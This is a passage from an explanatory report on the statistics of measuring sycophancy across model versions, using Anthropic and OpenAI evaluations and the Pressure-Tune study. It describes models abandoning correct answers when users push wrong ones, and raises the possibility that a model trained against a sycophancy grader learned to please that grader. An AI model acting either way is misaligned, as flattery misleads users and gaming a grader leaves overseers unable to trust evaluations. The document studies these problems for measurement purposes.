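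An earlier Anthropic test used a broad set of older conversations without selecting for inappropriate replies, so its figures for how often models corrected course cannot serve as a baseline for the newer test.

Anthropic also warns that many things change between model generations, so it cannot say how much its new training data contributed. Better statistics would not solve this, because a paired test can show that Opus 4.7 is less sycophantic than Opus 4.6 on these conversations, but not why. To measure the data's effect, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without.

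### OpenAI's offline scores, A/B tests and replays

OpenAI measured the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in two ways. One was an offline test using messages that resembled real traffic and might provoke a bad response. The sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model, and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before answering. The GPT-5 system card gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these scores.

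Every model received the same messages, so a paired analysis was possible. If the scores are failure rates, detecting the difference between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main with 80% power requires about 80 to 180 messages, depending on the share of messages on which only one of the two models fails. An evaluation set could easily be that large. Detecting the difference between the two GPT-5 models requires about 650 to 5,000 messages, so their ranking is much less certain. If the judge awarded partial scores, fewer messages might be enough.

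A more serious concern is that the improvement in the score may not all reflect a reduction in sycophancy. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward based on a sycophancy score for responses to production-like conversations. If the same or a similar grader produced the offline results, part of the improvement could come from learning which responses that grader scores well. Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to train on their judge for this reason.

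The second measurement came from early A/B tests with real users. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The new model was used from the start of these conversations, and users could react to its replies. But the two models had different users and different conversation topics, so the replies were not paired.

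Without the original failure rate, readers cannot judge how precise the 69% reduction is, or whether the 75% reduction is really larger. If sycophancy fell from 3% of replies to 0.9%, an unpaired test would need about 700 replies per version for 80% power. If it fell from 0.3% to 0.09%, the test would need about 7,000 per version. If the sample included several replies from the same user, the right cluster would be the user, and these numbers would be higher.

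OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later reported larger changes on related behaviour. The August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model answered the same sets of difficult conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health. Differences this large would be statistically significant with a few dozen independent conversations.

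The selection of cases limits these results more than sampling error does. OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A fall in failures from 49% to 2% on such a set could mean a much smaller absolute change in everyday use.

For GPT-5.4's longer simulated conversations, OpenAI says that it evaluates whether any assistant reply breaks policy, but it reports the share of all replies that comply. It also reported this share for GPT-5.5 Instant. Results can differ greatly depending on whether the unit of analysis is the reply or the conversation. If every conversation has 20 replies and exactly one breaks policy, 95% of replies comply but every conversation contains a failure. Any standard error for the share of replies should still treat the scenario as the unit.

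Another way to deal with selection is to replay stored traffic. OpenAI argues that conventional evaluations are less informative about how often a behaviour occurs, because developers choose situations in which it has already appeared. For GPT-5.4, the company took conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.2 traffic and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply. It used the results to estimate rates of disallowed content and deception, and the same design would work for sycophancy. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.5, using GPT-5.4 traffic.

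Representative samples must be large when failures are rare. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. An unpaired test would need about 100,000 conversations for each version to detect a halving of that rate with 80% power. Pairing could reduce this to about 34,000 conversations, but only if the new version passed every conversation that the old one passed. If the two versions failed in entirely different conversations, pairing would not help.

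OpenAI notes that it cannot reproduce every production context faithfully, and that its traffic and grading systems change over time. A developer who uses the old version's stored replies as a baseline for newly generated ones may therefore measure some of these differences as well as the difference between versions. This is another reason to regenerate the old version's replies too.

OpenAI uses the replays mainly to look for serious deterioration before a release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that the method generally outperformed traditional evaluations. An estimate precise enough to warn of a large increase may be too imprecise to confirm a small improvement, so a developer testing a sycophancy fix would need to plan the sample size separately.

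### A resistance rate that mixes two kinds of question

Pooling can mislead even when each conversation has a single verdict. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) developed Pressure-Tune, which fine-tunes models on dialogues in which the assistant rejects a user's mistaken suggestion. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question and then had the user propose a wrong answer. If the model's first answer was right, they tested whether it abandoned that answer. If it was wrong, the user proposed a different wrong answer, and they tested whether the model switched to it.

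Their overall "sycophancy resistance rate" combines the two cases. The published counts for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions, show how this can reverse a comparison:

| Model | Gave in after a correct first answer | Gave in after a wrong first answer | Gave in overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 of 82 (59%) | 110 of 116 (95%) | 158 of 198 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 117 of 174 (67%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 141 of 198 (71%) |

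Gemini gave in more often both when its first answer was correct and when it was wrong, but less often overall. This is because it answered more questions correctly at the start, and models are less likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. An ordinary unpaired test of the overall rates gives a p-value of 0.047 in Gemini's favour. Within each group the difference is against Gemini, although neither difference is significant.

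The same thing could happen in a before-and-after test if the new version were more accurate. Suppose GPT-4.1 kept the same two rates of giving in but answered 174 questions correctly at first instead of 82. Its overall resistance rate would rise from 20% to 37%, even though it would be no better at withstanding pressure in either case.

Zhang and colleagues report that Pressure-Tune did not reduce accuracy. If accuracy also did not rise much, the mix of questions would have stayed nearly the same and the overall rate would be a reasonable guide to the method's effect. A developer can check this by reporting the two cases separately and running McNemar's test on the questions that both versions first answered correctly. That test leaves out any question where the change altered the first answer, so the developer should also report how many there were.
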